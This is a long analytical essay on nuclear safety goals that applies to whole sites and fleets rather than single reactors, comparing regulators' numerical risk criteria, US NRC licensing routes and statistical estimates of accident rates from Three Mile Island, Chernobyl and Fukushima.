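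ONR also has figures for how often accidents could give someone off the site a particular dose, but it applies these to each facility. For doses above 1,000 millisieverts (100 rem), the upper level is 10⁻⁴ accidents per year. If each reactor counts as a facility, four reactors could each meet this level and together have 4 × 10⁻⁴ such accidents per year. The site-wide figures for deaths then limit the total.

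None of these figures is binding. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, and ONR says in the draft that its risk framework "has no legal status". A plant that exceeds an upper level may keep running if the operator shows that no further short-term improvements are reasonably practicable. Inspectors then expect a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and otherwise consider shutting the plant down.

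Britain already limits the routine dose from a whole site and sets a smaller allowance for each new source. According to a comment in ONR's *SAPs 2014*, a table of responses to an earlier draft, a single new source should give a member of the public less than 0.3 millisieverts a year, and the whole site must stay within the public limit of 1 millisievert. Three new sources at 0.3 millisieverts each would leave 0.1 for everything else. A regulator could divide an allowance for accident risk in the same way, although doses are much easier to measure than the frequency of rare accidents.

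The Dutch regulator gives extra weight to large accidents. Its limit on accidents that cause n early deaths, for n above 10, is 10⁻³ ÷ n² per year. That allows an accident with 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and one with 200 deaths once in 40 million. If releases from two reactors doubled the number of deaths, the accident would have to be a quarter as frequent. The Netherlands has only one operating power reactor, so the formula has not yet restricted a multi-unit site there.

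In South Korea, the debate is about sites with many reactors close to large populations, such as Kori. The Korean regulator applies its risk figures to each reactor separately. If eight reactors each just met the figure for early deaths, their separate risks to people living nearby would add up to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, not counting combined releases. To keep the whole site within the figure for one reactor, each reactor's risk could be no more than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The survey lists no Korean figure for a whole site.

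Canada has done more to assess whole sites than to set goals for them. Several of its plants have four or more reactors that share a containment system. Ontario Power Generation assessed the whole site at Pickering, near Toronto, in the 2010s. The Canadian figures in the survey, including the limits that operators set for existing plants, are all per reactor-year, so none can be used directly to judge a site's total risk.

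The IAEA has also worked on a hierarchy of safety goals. The top level is the general aim of protecting people and the environment, followed by considerations for a whole site and then specific goals for each facility. The hierarchy is advisory, and countries choose their own figures. A regulator that followed it would at least have to explain how a limit for one reactor contributes to the safety of the site.

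International bodies have not agreed on what the site figure should be. NEA's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2019) reported that countries were still exploring whether single-unit assessments were enough for multi-unit sites. *Multi-Module Risk Assessments* (Wishart, Thornsbury and Maioli, 2026) reported that a forum of regulators that the IAEA set up to discuss small modular reactors found no acceptance criteria or accepted guidance for measures of multi-unit risk. In July 2026, Gordon and colleagues still called the definition of site goals an open question.

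### Modular and advanced plants in the United States

The American health objectives have applied to each reactor since 1983, and NRC regulations set no general numerical limit on the combined accident risk of a site. The information the agency requests about accidents at several reactors depends on how a company applies for its licence.

Until 2026, companies applied under Part 50 or Part 52 of the NRC's regulations. Part 50 has separate construction and operating licences, while Part 52 lets a company combine the two and use a design that the NRC has already certified. In *NRC Staff Responses to Questions re*, Lauron (2023) confirmed for the NRC staff that neither route requires a multi-unit PRA model. Applicants should still search systematically for accidents that could affect several reactors, and the PRA should reflect any effects they identify from shared equipment, human actions and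 initiating events.

Under the NRC's review plan, staff reviewing a plant with several small pressurized water modules check that the applicant has identified accident sequences that could damage several cores or cause large releases from several modules. They also check that the applicant has chosen designs and operating methods to prevent these sequences, and has shown that the sequences are not "significant contributors to risk". The passage does not define "significant" with a number.

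On the invented site, the share of accidents that damage more than one core falls from 26% before the separation to 6% afterwards. That 6% would still cause nearly half of the risk of early death, so whether an applicant could reasonably call these accidents insignificant depends on which risk the applicant measures.

Wishart and colleagues also found that the boundary between a module and an ordinary reactor is unclear. Draft NRC guidance describes a multi-module plant as one whose reactors share a building and could physically affect one another. That definition would cover some large Canadian plants as well as small modular ones. The passage in the review plan applies only to small modular designs, although an accident can also spread between large reactors.

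Designers of reactors not cooled by ordinary water have another option, NEI 18-04. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published this method in 2019. Designers who use it compare the plant's total risk with the two health objectives (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*). The comparison helps them decide which equipment and events matter most for safety, but it is not a condition for a licence.

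NEI 18-04 expresses frequencies per plant-year, and a plant may contain one or more modules. Wishart and colleagues interpret this as applying a single-unit measure to a multi-module site. If the invented site were one plant, its risk of early death before the separation would be 6 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year, above the objective. If the company instead described it as two plants with two modules each, with half the risk assigned to each plant, both would pass at 3 × 10⁻⁷, although people living nearby would face the same risk.

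The newest licensing route is Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies can choose it for any type of reactor. The NRC staff had wanted to require every Part 53 applicant to meet the health objectives, which would have become a licensing requirement for the first time. White, who works for a group that supports advanced reactors, argued that this requirement would in effect force applicants to produce a detailed PRA and prevent them from using other methods.

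The Commission rejected the staff's requirement. Commissioner David Wright voted to let each applicant propose its own risk measure, whether the health objectives, core damage frequency or a new one. The final rule is similar. For accidents outside the standard set that a plant's design must withstand, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive risk measures that the NRC accepts, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

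K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) lists effects across several modules among the subjects a Part 53 risk assessment should cover. Part 53 applicants should therefore have to study multi-module accidents, but they can propose how to measure the risk and how much is acceptable. The NRC could insist on a measure for the whole site, or it could accept a different basis from each applicant, which would make the results hard to compare.

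NRC's *Part 53* makes this choice more important because it describes an option to build in densely populated areas if the benefits to society compare well with the risks. An applicant could not make that comparison properly without counting every reactor on the site.

In March 2026, the NRC issued *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which advises designers to start from a "blank sheet of paper" when identifying possible accidents instead of relying on an existing list. This should help with modular plants, because standard lists mostly describe events at one reactor.

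A separate proposed rule, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would revise Parts 50 and 52. None of the major provisions it lists would limit site risk, but several could affect multi-unit sites. One would let companies depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. These criteria include Criterion 5, which restricts the sharing of safety equipment between reactors.

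The proposal comes with draft guidance on sorting events by numerical thresholds. Sorting them by frequency per reactor could give different results from sorting them by frequency per plant. Suppose, as an invented example, that designers can give less attention to events expected less than once in a million years. An event with a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year at each of a plant's four reactors is below the threshold for each reactor, but its frequency for the whole plant is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is above the threshold.

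In August 2026 the NRC also published its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) on how staff should review risk assessments, and invited comments until 21 September. The table gives the legal status of each document.

| Document | Relevance to several reactors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 52 | Applicants must analyse how modules with common systems could operate together | Binding on companies that use this route |
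| Review plan, chapter 19.0 | Staff check accidents that affect several small modules | Guidance for staff |
| NEI 18-04 | Measures total risk per plant-year | Voluntary method that the NRC accepts for some designs |
| Part 53 | Applicants propose measures of the plant's total risk | Binding on companies that use this route, from April 2026 |
| Guide on licensing events, March 2026 | Applicants search for events without a standard list | Final, but voluntary |
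| Rule to revise Parts 50 and 52, 2026 | Would allow departures from design criteria, including the one on sharing | Proposal |
| Guidance on event thresholds, 2026 | Would sort events by frequency | Draft, and voluntary if adopted |
| Guidance on reviewing risk assessments, August 2026 | Would help staff judge PRAs and other methods | Draft |

### The case for site goals

The strongest reason to set a goal for the whole site is that the people living nearby bear the total risk. Someone exposed to radiation from one of four reactors is no better off because each reactor met its own limit. Britain already applies this reasoning to routine radiation doses, for which the public limit covers the whole site.

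The total risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the Korean example is one early death a year for every 250,000 people exposed, well below the British upper level of 10⁻⁴. Supporters of per-reactor goals could fairly cite this figure to defend the present level of safety. But it does not justify letting the limit rise with every new reactor, because if 4 × 10⁻⁶ is acceptable, a regulator could adopt it as the limit for a site.

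A site goal would also make operators look for accidents that separate PRAs miss. Rocky Summit of the engineering company Enercon told an NRC conference that American guidance still largely treats the units on a site in "silos", Nuclear Engineering International reported. He asked how anyone would notice if two or four releases, each below the regulatory limit, added up to something serious. A regulator could require this analysis without setting a limit, and the NRC has moved in that direction for modular plants. But without a limit to meet, operators have less reason to act on what they find.

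### Objections and replies

The NRC rejected a site limit in 1983 to avoid a bias against sites with several reactors. The objection is still a good one, because reactors on one site can share equipment, specialists and an emergency organisation. A company that spreads its reactors across several sites to meet a limit may lose these advantages and expose more people to risk.

The objection is much stronger against a site limit on core damage than against one on cancer risk. If cancer risks added up, about 30 reactors like the two in the NRC's site study could together stay within a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about 25 with a rough addition for shutdown accidents. A limit on cancer risk would therefore hardly affect that site. But its site core damage frequency was more than twice a site limit of 10⁻⁴.

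Old reactors could also use up the allowance and keep out much safer new ones, a problem that divided the NRC's advisers in 2005. Regulators already face a similar problem when an operator wants to change an existing plant. Switzerland allows a change that raises core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year if the plant meets other conditions. Slovakia also checks that the combined effect of several small changes does not make the plant exceed its goals.

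A regulator could treat a new reactor as a change to the site. On the invented site, a new reactor that added 10⁻⁸ to the neighbours' risk of early death would raise the total by less than 2%. The regulator could approve it on condition that the company also separated the old reactors' equipment, which would reduce the risk by 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, or 34 times what the new reactor added. A rigid site limit would block both the new reactor and the improvement. The British approach is more flexible because a site above the upper level must make every reasonably practicable improvement but does not automatically have to close.

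A site goal would also be hard to apply when the NRC certifies a design without a site or approves a site without a reactor, an objection some of its advisers raised in 2004. The 2026 proposal could make this harder by removing the expiry date from early site permits, since a company might then choose its reactors decades after the NRC approved the site.

However, the NRC makes a later decision when a company applies to build a particular design at a particular site. It could certify the design for a stated number of modules and a stated strength of earthquake, then check the site goal when it reviews that application. A company might then discover late in the process that the goal allows only six modules at its site instead of eight. An early estimate would reduce that risk but add work to a process that the agency is trying to shorten.

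The most difficult objection is that the numbers may be too uncertain. Members of the conference panel worried that they had too few failures to learn from. One industry database holds only about 100 events, and Nuclear Engineering International reported a warning about "extrapolating beyond the data" for accidents that involve five, six or seven component failures. Analysts need to know how often six generators fail together before they can be confident that a site meets a limit on such accidents.

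This could easily change the verdict on the invented site. After the separation, its multi-unit core damage frequency is 9 × 10⁻⁶, just within the limit of 10⁻⁵. If the true figure could be three times higher or lower, it lies between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so it is unclear whether the site meets the limit. Site core damage frequency is less sensitive to assumptions about coupling, as the NRC's study showed, but it can also make dependent reactors look safer.

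This is a good reason not to shut a plant just because its result is slightly above a limit. It is a weaker reason to have no site goal, since the goals for single reactors also depend on uncertain estimates of earthquakes and common-cause failures. ONR's two levels are a practical way to handle this uncertainty. A site far above the upper level needs attention even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three. For a site between the levels, inspectors can focus on whether a particular improvement is worth making.

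The best-supported choice is to limit health risk from the whole site, keep the per-reactor core damage goals, and estimate the risk of multi-unit accidents separately. Operators would have to report and explain that estimate, but would not automatically fail because of it. This would take more work than the current American system, mainly because few plants have a Level 3 PRA.

Even a good site goal would not account for links between sites. Wishart and colleagues report that some designers want to run reactors on more than one site from a central control room. No regulator has approved this, but the NRC wrote Part 53 to allow some operations from remote facilities. A mistake or failure in a shared control room could affect every site connected to it, even if each site met its own limit.

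## From Three Mile Island to 2026: accident risk across the whole fleet

A site that exactly met a goal of 10⁻⁴ accidents per year would average one accident in 10,000 years, so its history is too short to test the calculation well. The world's reactors together have run long enough for a rough test. According to the IAEA, they had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years by 17 January 2026. The IAEA listed 417 reactors in operation in July, so the total was about 20,900 by early December.

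### Three accidents or five cores

In that time, three accidents at commercial power plants caused severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The Fukushima accident damaged three cores, so the three accidents damaged five in all. Chernobyl and Fukushima also released large amounts of radioactive material.

| Counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | 95% range |
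|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage accidents | 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Damaged cores, treated as independent | 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Damaged cores, grouped into three accidents | 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents with a large release | 2 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The range in the first row runs from the rate at which three or more accidents would have had a 2.5% chance of happening to the rate at which three or fewer would have had that chance. The range in the second row is too narrow because one tsunami damaged three of the five cores. The third row is the range for accidents multiplied by 5/3, the average number of cores damaged per accident.

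The usual core damage goal applies to each reactor, so it should be compared with the number of damaged cores, which is five. If every reactor had just met 10⁻⁴, the expected number by now would be 2.1. At 5/3 cores per accident, that means 1.25 accidents, and the chance of three or more would have been 13%. The record is somewhat worse than the goal, but bad luck could explain the difference. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the record and 10⁻⁵, the figure many countries now use, because at 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year the chance of three or more would have been about one in 770.

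The record for releases is much worse. At 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the expected number of large releases worldwide would have been 0.02, and the chance of two or more would have been about one in 4,600. Chernobyl had no Western-style containment, and its Soviet designers were not working to an American goal. But even excluding Chernobyl, the chance of at least one large release would have been only 2%.

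### Which accidents the studies count

Statisticians who studied the record after 2011 reached very different accident rates, partly because they counted different accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a list of ten partial or complete core melts since 1959, counting Fukushima as one accident. Besides Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the list includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, one at Chapelcross in Scotland, one at Greifswald in East Germany, and three at early American reactors, two of them experimental.

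Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, left out military and experimental reactors and counted four core melts: Chapelcross, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. With 14,766 reactor-years to the end of 2011, they estimated one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% range from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They took their accidents from lists by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Neither list seems to count the two Saint-Laurent accidents as core melts, although they happened at power reactors. Including them would have raised the estimated rate by half.

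They forecast about three core melts (range 0.8 to 7.7) in 25 years for a world with 443 reactors. In an earlier, shorter account, *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) wrote that more than one core melt could occur within the next decade. The world's reactors have run for about 6,100 reactor-years since the end of 2011 without a core melt. The table compares this record with several constant core-melt rates.

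| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Core melts expected since 2011 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴, the usual goal | 0.6 | 54% |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, from four core melts | 1.7 | 19% |
| 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, from ten core melts | 4.1 | 2% |

The years without a serious accident are strong evidence that the highest rate is too high for today's reactors, but only weak evidence against Rose and Sweeting's estimate, which is still defensible.

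### Four answers from the same ten accidents

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque mainly wanted to know how much one new accident should change the estimate. They fitted four models to the same ten core melts and compared the results for 2010 and 2011. The last column applies the 2011 rate to a worldwide fleet of 433 reactors.

| Model | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2011 | Average time between core melts |
|---|---|---|---|
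| Constant rate | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 years |
| Constant rate, combined with an earlier PRA estimate | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 years |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72 years |
| More weight on recent years | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 years |

The constant-rate models wrongly treat reactors of 1960 and 2010 as equally safe. In the third model, the accident rate halves about every six years. This fits the cluster of early accidents, but nobody knows how long such a steep decline will last.

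Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred the fourth model. Each year it multiplies the weight of past experience by about 0.81, so by 2011 Chernobyl had less than 1% of its original weight. The estimate had therefore become very low by 2010, and a single accident raised it 44-fold (tenfold, according to their abstract). They argued that an accident can reveal weaknesses that many plants share, such as outdated estimates of natural hazards or a regulator too close to the industry.

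That argument is good, but the number is not a credible forecast, because it implies a 57% chance of a core melt somewhere in the following year. Steady improvement in reactor safety would also be a simpler explanation for the model's statistical test result than links between accidents. Recent years would then be a better guide than old ones even if every accident were independent.

The same paper criticizes a calculation by Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche, who wrote in a French newspaper in 2011 that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was certain. They divided four exploded reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years. They then multiplied this rate by 30 years and by the number of reactors, which gave 0.5 for France's 58 reactors and 1.2 for Europe's 143. They read these results as probabilities of about 50% and more than 100%.

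Those figures are expected numbers of damaged reactors. The chance of at least one damaged reactor, 1 − exp(−NLT), is 39% for France and 71% for Europe. The four reactors were damaged in only two accidents, and counting accidents instead of reactors lowers the chances to 22% and 46%. These are still high enough to worry about, but with both corrections the figure for France is less than half the published one.

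### Counting costs

Because core melts are so rare, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measures accidents by their cost. It covers 174 events since 1946 at power plants, mines, fuel factories and other nuclear energy facilities, each of which killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. The cost of an event includes cleanup, evacuation, lost property and other losses, plus $6 million for each death.

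Events costing more than $20 million happened 0.002 to 0.003 times per reactor-year, or about once a year worldwide. The rate had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, but the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. After Three Mile Island, the typical event became cheaper, while the very expensive ones became more extreme. For events since 1980, they estimated:

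Chance that an event costs more than x = (20 ÷ x)^0.55, with x in millions of dollars

On this curve, about 12% of events over $20 million cost more than $1 billion, and about 0.7% cost more than Fukushima, which they put at roughly $166 billion. With 388 reactors and 0.003 events per reactor-year, an event at least as costly as Fukushima would happen about once in 123 years on average. The time until the chance reaches 50% is shorter, at about 85 years:

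0.693 × 123 years ≈ 85 years

The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), estimates a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. The preprint gave 50 and 10 years. Uncertainty in the exponent alone could account for most of the published range for Fukushima. The calculation above gives 54 years with an exponent of 0.5 and 134 years with 0.6, and the data fit either value.

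Such a forecast depends heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima, which together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the published data combined. With an exponent below 1, the average cost is mathematically infinite unless analysts assume a largest possible accident. Wheatley and colleagues estimated average losses of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum were ten times higher.

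These results are not directly comparable with core damage goals. A plant may lose billions of dollars without damaging its core, and the cost of a release depends on the value of the land downwind. But the losses do include evacuation and contaminated land, which most numerical goals leave out.

### Old accidents and improved plants

The industry replies that old accidents don't reflect the risk of plants that engineers have since improved. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* emphasizes that operators have upgraded older plants throughout their lives. It cites a 2010 report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which the calculated frequency of a large release is 1,600 times lower for the latest designs than for the earliest reactors as first built.

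Operators changed their control room training and emergency instructions after Three Mile Island, and bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. Few of today's reactors resemble the experimental ones on the list of ten core melts. But most of the fleet still belongs to the generation before the latest designs, so the factor of 1,600 is a poor guide to the average reactor now running. Both figures behind that factor are also calculated, and if analysts omitted the same hazard from both, the improvement could be much smaller than it appears.

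The accident lists show some evidence of improvement, though less than one might expect. Using Sovacool's list of 99 events, Rose and Sweeting estimated that the chance of an accident or incident at a reactor fell from 1% a year in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, while operating experience grew more than 150-fold. Using the Guardian's list of 16 events, they found no detectable improvement.

Neither list is a reliable sample. The United States had 54 of Sovacool's 99 events, but at the rate in other countries it would have had about 15. American plants may have had more accidents, or American authorities may have published more of them. The Guardian's events are only about four times as frequent as core melts. In any well-run industry, small failures should outnumber disasters by far more than that, so the list must be missing many of them.

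An analyst who discards every accident that led to reforms will always count zero accidents. One who excludes Chernobyl because of its design should also exclude the operating years of similar reactors. Leaving out Chernobyl but keeping those years gives two accidents in 20,900 reactor-years, still about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Starting after Fukushima gives none in 6,100, but that is compatible with any rate up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ would require about 30,000 consecutive reactor-years without core damage, or 72 years with 417 reactors.

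Past accidents imply a much higher risk than risk assessments do. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) compare the two for a fleet of 400 reactors. The rate from past events, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, implies one major accident every 25 years, while the rate from risk assessments, 10⁻⁶, implies one every 2,500 years.

A statistician can combine the two by treating a risk assessment as if it were earlier experience. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque did this with an American estimate from 1990, which they treated as one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the three accidents to date gives:

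(1 + 3) ÷ (10,000 + 20,900) = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

They also cite a 2008 industry estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for American plants. Treating that as one accident in 50,000 reactor-years lowers the combined rate to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The result depends on how many reactor-years of experience the estimate is counted as, and there is no agreed way to choose that number. A range of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year seems a reasonable summary of the past. The present fleet's rate is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because the improvements did reduce risk.

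### One defect in many reactors

All these estimates treat accidents at different sites as independent once the rate is known. Reactors far apart rarely have accidents on the same day, but they can share a hidden weakness for decades. A designer may repeat a poor pipe layout at every plant in a series, or a supplier may sell the same faulty valve to several companies. Analysts can also make the same mistake at every plant, since they often use the same failure data, software and list of hazards.

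In late 2021, EDF, which operates all of France's power reactors, found cracks at Civaux 1 during a ten-year inspection. The cracks were in stainless steel pipes connected to the main cooling circuit, including pipes that deliver emergency cooling water. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical strain and hot water together slowly crack a metal that would withstand either alone.

EDF shut down the three other reactors of the same design and found the problem there too, then at Penly 1, which has a different design. By the spring of 2022 it had taken 12 of its 56 reactors out of service to look for cracks or repair them. EDF and the French regulator concluded that the layout of the pipes was a main cause, because it let water at different temperatures strain the metal. The four reactors at Civaux and Chooz, where the problem first appeared, were EDF's newest in operation, so age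 alone would have been a poor guide to where the cracks were.

No accident followed. If one of these pipes had broken, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the break and possibly part of the system for replacing it. Plants have backup systems for such a break, so most breaks should not lead to core damage. But a PRA based on the assumption that breaks were very rare would have understated the risk at every reactor with the same layout.

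Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 56 reactors with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ each, and that a shared defect raises it to 10⁻⁴ at 16 of them. The expected number of accidents in ten years goes from 0.0056 to:

(40 × 10⁻⁵ + 16 × 10⁻⁴) × 10 = 0.02

The defect more than triples the fleet's risk, and a multi-unit PRA for one site would miss the defect if it used the same pipe data. Adding a coupling factor between neighbouring reactors would not help either, because the error is in the pipe-break frequency, not in the chance of two pipes breaking together.

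Standard designs also help inspectors find defects. Once EDF had found cracks at one reactor, its inspectors knew where to look at the others. If the 56 reactors in the fleet all had unrelated designs, a defect would affect fewer of them, but inspectors would learn less about the others from finding it. The French inspections were expensive because they came all at once. Nuclear output fell by nearly a quarter in 2022, partly because of the cracks, when Europe was short of gas. A less independent regulator might have come under strong pressure to let the reactors run.

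### What shared uncertainty does to the odds

In the earlier example, a fleet of 100 reactors was more likely to have repeated accidents when its core damage frequency could be either of two values than when it was known. Real uncertainty covers many possible values, and a gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe it. This is a curve for positive quantities whose spread depends on a number called the shape. A smaller shape means greater uncertainty.

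Take 2,000 reactor-years and an average rate of 10⁻⁴, so that the expected number of accidents, μ, is 0.2. With a shape k of 0.5, there is an even chance that the true rate is below 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and a 5% chance that it is above 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging over all the possible rates gives:

Chance of no accident = (k ÷ (k + μ))^k = (0.5 ÷ 0.7)^0.5 = 84.5%

Chance of exactly one = 84.5% × k × μ ÷ (k + μ) = 84.5% × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 12.1%

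That leaves a 3.4% chance of two or more. The next table compares this with a known rate and repeats the calculation for the world's 417 reactors over 20 years.

| Accidents | 2,000 reactor-years, known rate | 2,000 reactor-years, shared uncertainty | 8,340 reactor-years, known rate | 8,340 reactor-years, shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 15% | 57% | 39% |
| At least two | 1.8% | 3.4% | 20% | 20% |
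| At least three | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% | 11% |

The expected number of accidents is the same within each pair of columns. Uncertainty about the accident rate makes it more likely that there will be no accidents, because the true rate is probably below its average, but it also makes several accidents more likely. In the smaller fleet, it raises the chance of three or more sevenfold.

Building more reactors does not average this uncertainty away. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is:

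Variance = μ + μ² ÷ k

The first term comes from chance and the second from not knowing the accident rate. At μ = 0.2 they are 0.2 and 0.08, so chance matters more. In a fleet large enough to expect ten accidents, they are 10 and 200. Possible error in the risk models is therefore one of several sources of uncertainty for a small fleet, but it accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty for a very large one.

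We also learn more from an accident when the rate is uncertain. This gamma distribution is equivalent to having seen half an accident in 5,000 reactor-years. If one accident occurs in the next 2,000 reactor-years, the estimate rises to 1.5 ÷ 7,000, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about twice the earlier estimate. If none occurs, it falls to 7 × 10⁻⁵. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque were therefore right that Fukushima should change estimates for other plants, though an increase by a factor of two is more plausible than one by a factor of 44.

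The calculation assumes that every reactor's estimated accident rate is wrong by the same proportion, which is too strong an assumption when designs and regulators differ around the world. It also assumes that nobody responds to the first accident. If operators found and fixed the shared cause within a year or two, the chance of a second accident would be much closer to the figure for a known rate. Their response would need to cover reactors that had shown no sign of trouble, as EDF's did.

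### Dividing a fleet limit among its reactors

In the 1970s, American regulators worked backwards from a tolerable number of accidents to a limit for each reactor. Others have since tried to do the same. *The Future of Nuclear Power*, a 2003 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined a scenario in which world nuclear capacity roughly tripled to 1,000 gigawatts by 2050. According to a letter in *Inference*, the study estimated that the world would have four accidents between 2005 and 2055.

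At 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents per reactor-year, four accidents correspond to 40,000 reactor-years, or an average of 800 reactors for 50 years. The MIT group considered this unacceptable and wanted no more than one serious release in 50 years from the whole industry. An even division would give:

1 accident ÷ 40,000 reactor-years = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year

They called for 10⁻⁵, a tenfold reduction. The expected number of accidents over the 50 years would then be 0.4, and the chance of at least one would fall from 98% to 33%. The extra margin was sensible, because an expected number of one would still have meant a 26% chance of two or more. But the group set its limit for releases and then applied it to core damage. If only one core damage accident in ten led to a serious release, a core damage frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ would have met the fleet limit, so the existing goal would have been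 strict enough.

Vrijling and colleagues in the Netherlands developed a more general method, which can be used for any hazardous activity. They limit the expected number of deaths per year in the whole country plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly number varies:

Expected deaths + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

Here β is a policy factor, which is lower for risks that people do not choose. Suppose there are N installations, each with a frequency p of an accident that kills n people. If the accidents are independent and rare, the expected number of deaths is Npn and the standard deviation is about n × √(Np). The second is much larger, so the limit for each installation is approximately:

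p ≤ (100β ÷ 3)² ÷ (N × n²)

With β = 0.03 and 1,000 installations, this limit is 10⁻³ ÷ n² per year, the same as the Dutch regulator's limit for a single plant. Each installation may therefore have an accident with 100 deaths with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per year. The expected number of deaths nationwide is then 0.01 a year, and three standard deviations are 3 deaths, which is the whole allowance.

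Doubling the number of installations halves the accident frequency allowed at each, so the national frequency stays the same. Analysts can also include dependence between installations in the method. If the same accidents always struck two installations together, the standard deviation of the number of deaths would be about 1.4 times as large and the country would exceed its limit. The expected number of deaths would not change, so a limit on expected deaths alone would not account for this dependence.

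The result depends heavily on what counts as one activity. If nuclear power had its own national allowance with β = 0.03, the one Dutch power reactor would be allowed accidents 1,000 times as often as if it were counted among 1,000 chemical plants and other installations. A government would have to divide the total between industries before it could divide a share among reactors, and there is no technical answer to how it should divide the total.

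In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed limits of 0.4 early deaths and two later deaths per 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours. In 2005 it cited estimates that accidents at all US plants would cause about one early death and 90 later deaths a year. A hundred 1,000-megawatt reactors generate about 70 × 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours a year, so the estimates come to roughly 0.014 early deaths and 1.3 later deaths per 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours. The first figure is far below its proposed limit, and the second is also within its limit.

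The totals would also pass a national version of the 0.1% rule. The limits would be 100 accidental deaths and 500 cancer deaths a year, a thousandth of the country's 100,000 and 500,000. But Wallis added that the economic costs would probably fail a similar test. By very rough estimates, the expected costs of accidents at many sites would exceed the cost assigned to those 100 deaths. A fleet limit on deaths alone could therefore leave out most of the harm.

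### No regulator has a fleet limit

Gordon and colleagues' 2026 survey of more than 20 regulators and technical organisations includes no limit on accidents across a fleet. The numerical criteria apply to a reactor, a facility or a site. The American goal for risks to society is not numerical, and Commissioner Bernthal's 1986 goals for the whole country were a personal proposal. The Dutch limit has the form a national calculation would produce, but the regulator applies it to each plant.

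One reason, as with the national totals of the 1970s, is that no single licensee could be responsible for meeting such a limit. A company that had done nothing wrong might lose a licence because of another company's neglect. This is a convincing objection to writing a fleet limit into licences. It does not apply to a government deciding how many reactors to support, or to a regulator deciding how strict its rules for new designs should be, because those decisions already concern the fleet.

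The argument that benefits grow with the fleet is persuasive for deaths, and a limit on deaths per kilowatt-hour would take this into account. The argument is less persuasive for the damage that accidents do to the industry itself. All of Japan's reactors were shut down for a time after Fukushima, including those the tsunami never reached. If an accident at one reactor can close the others, more electricity may be lost per accident in a larger fleet, so the total harm from accidents could grow faster than the fleet.

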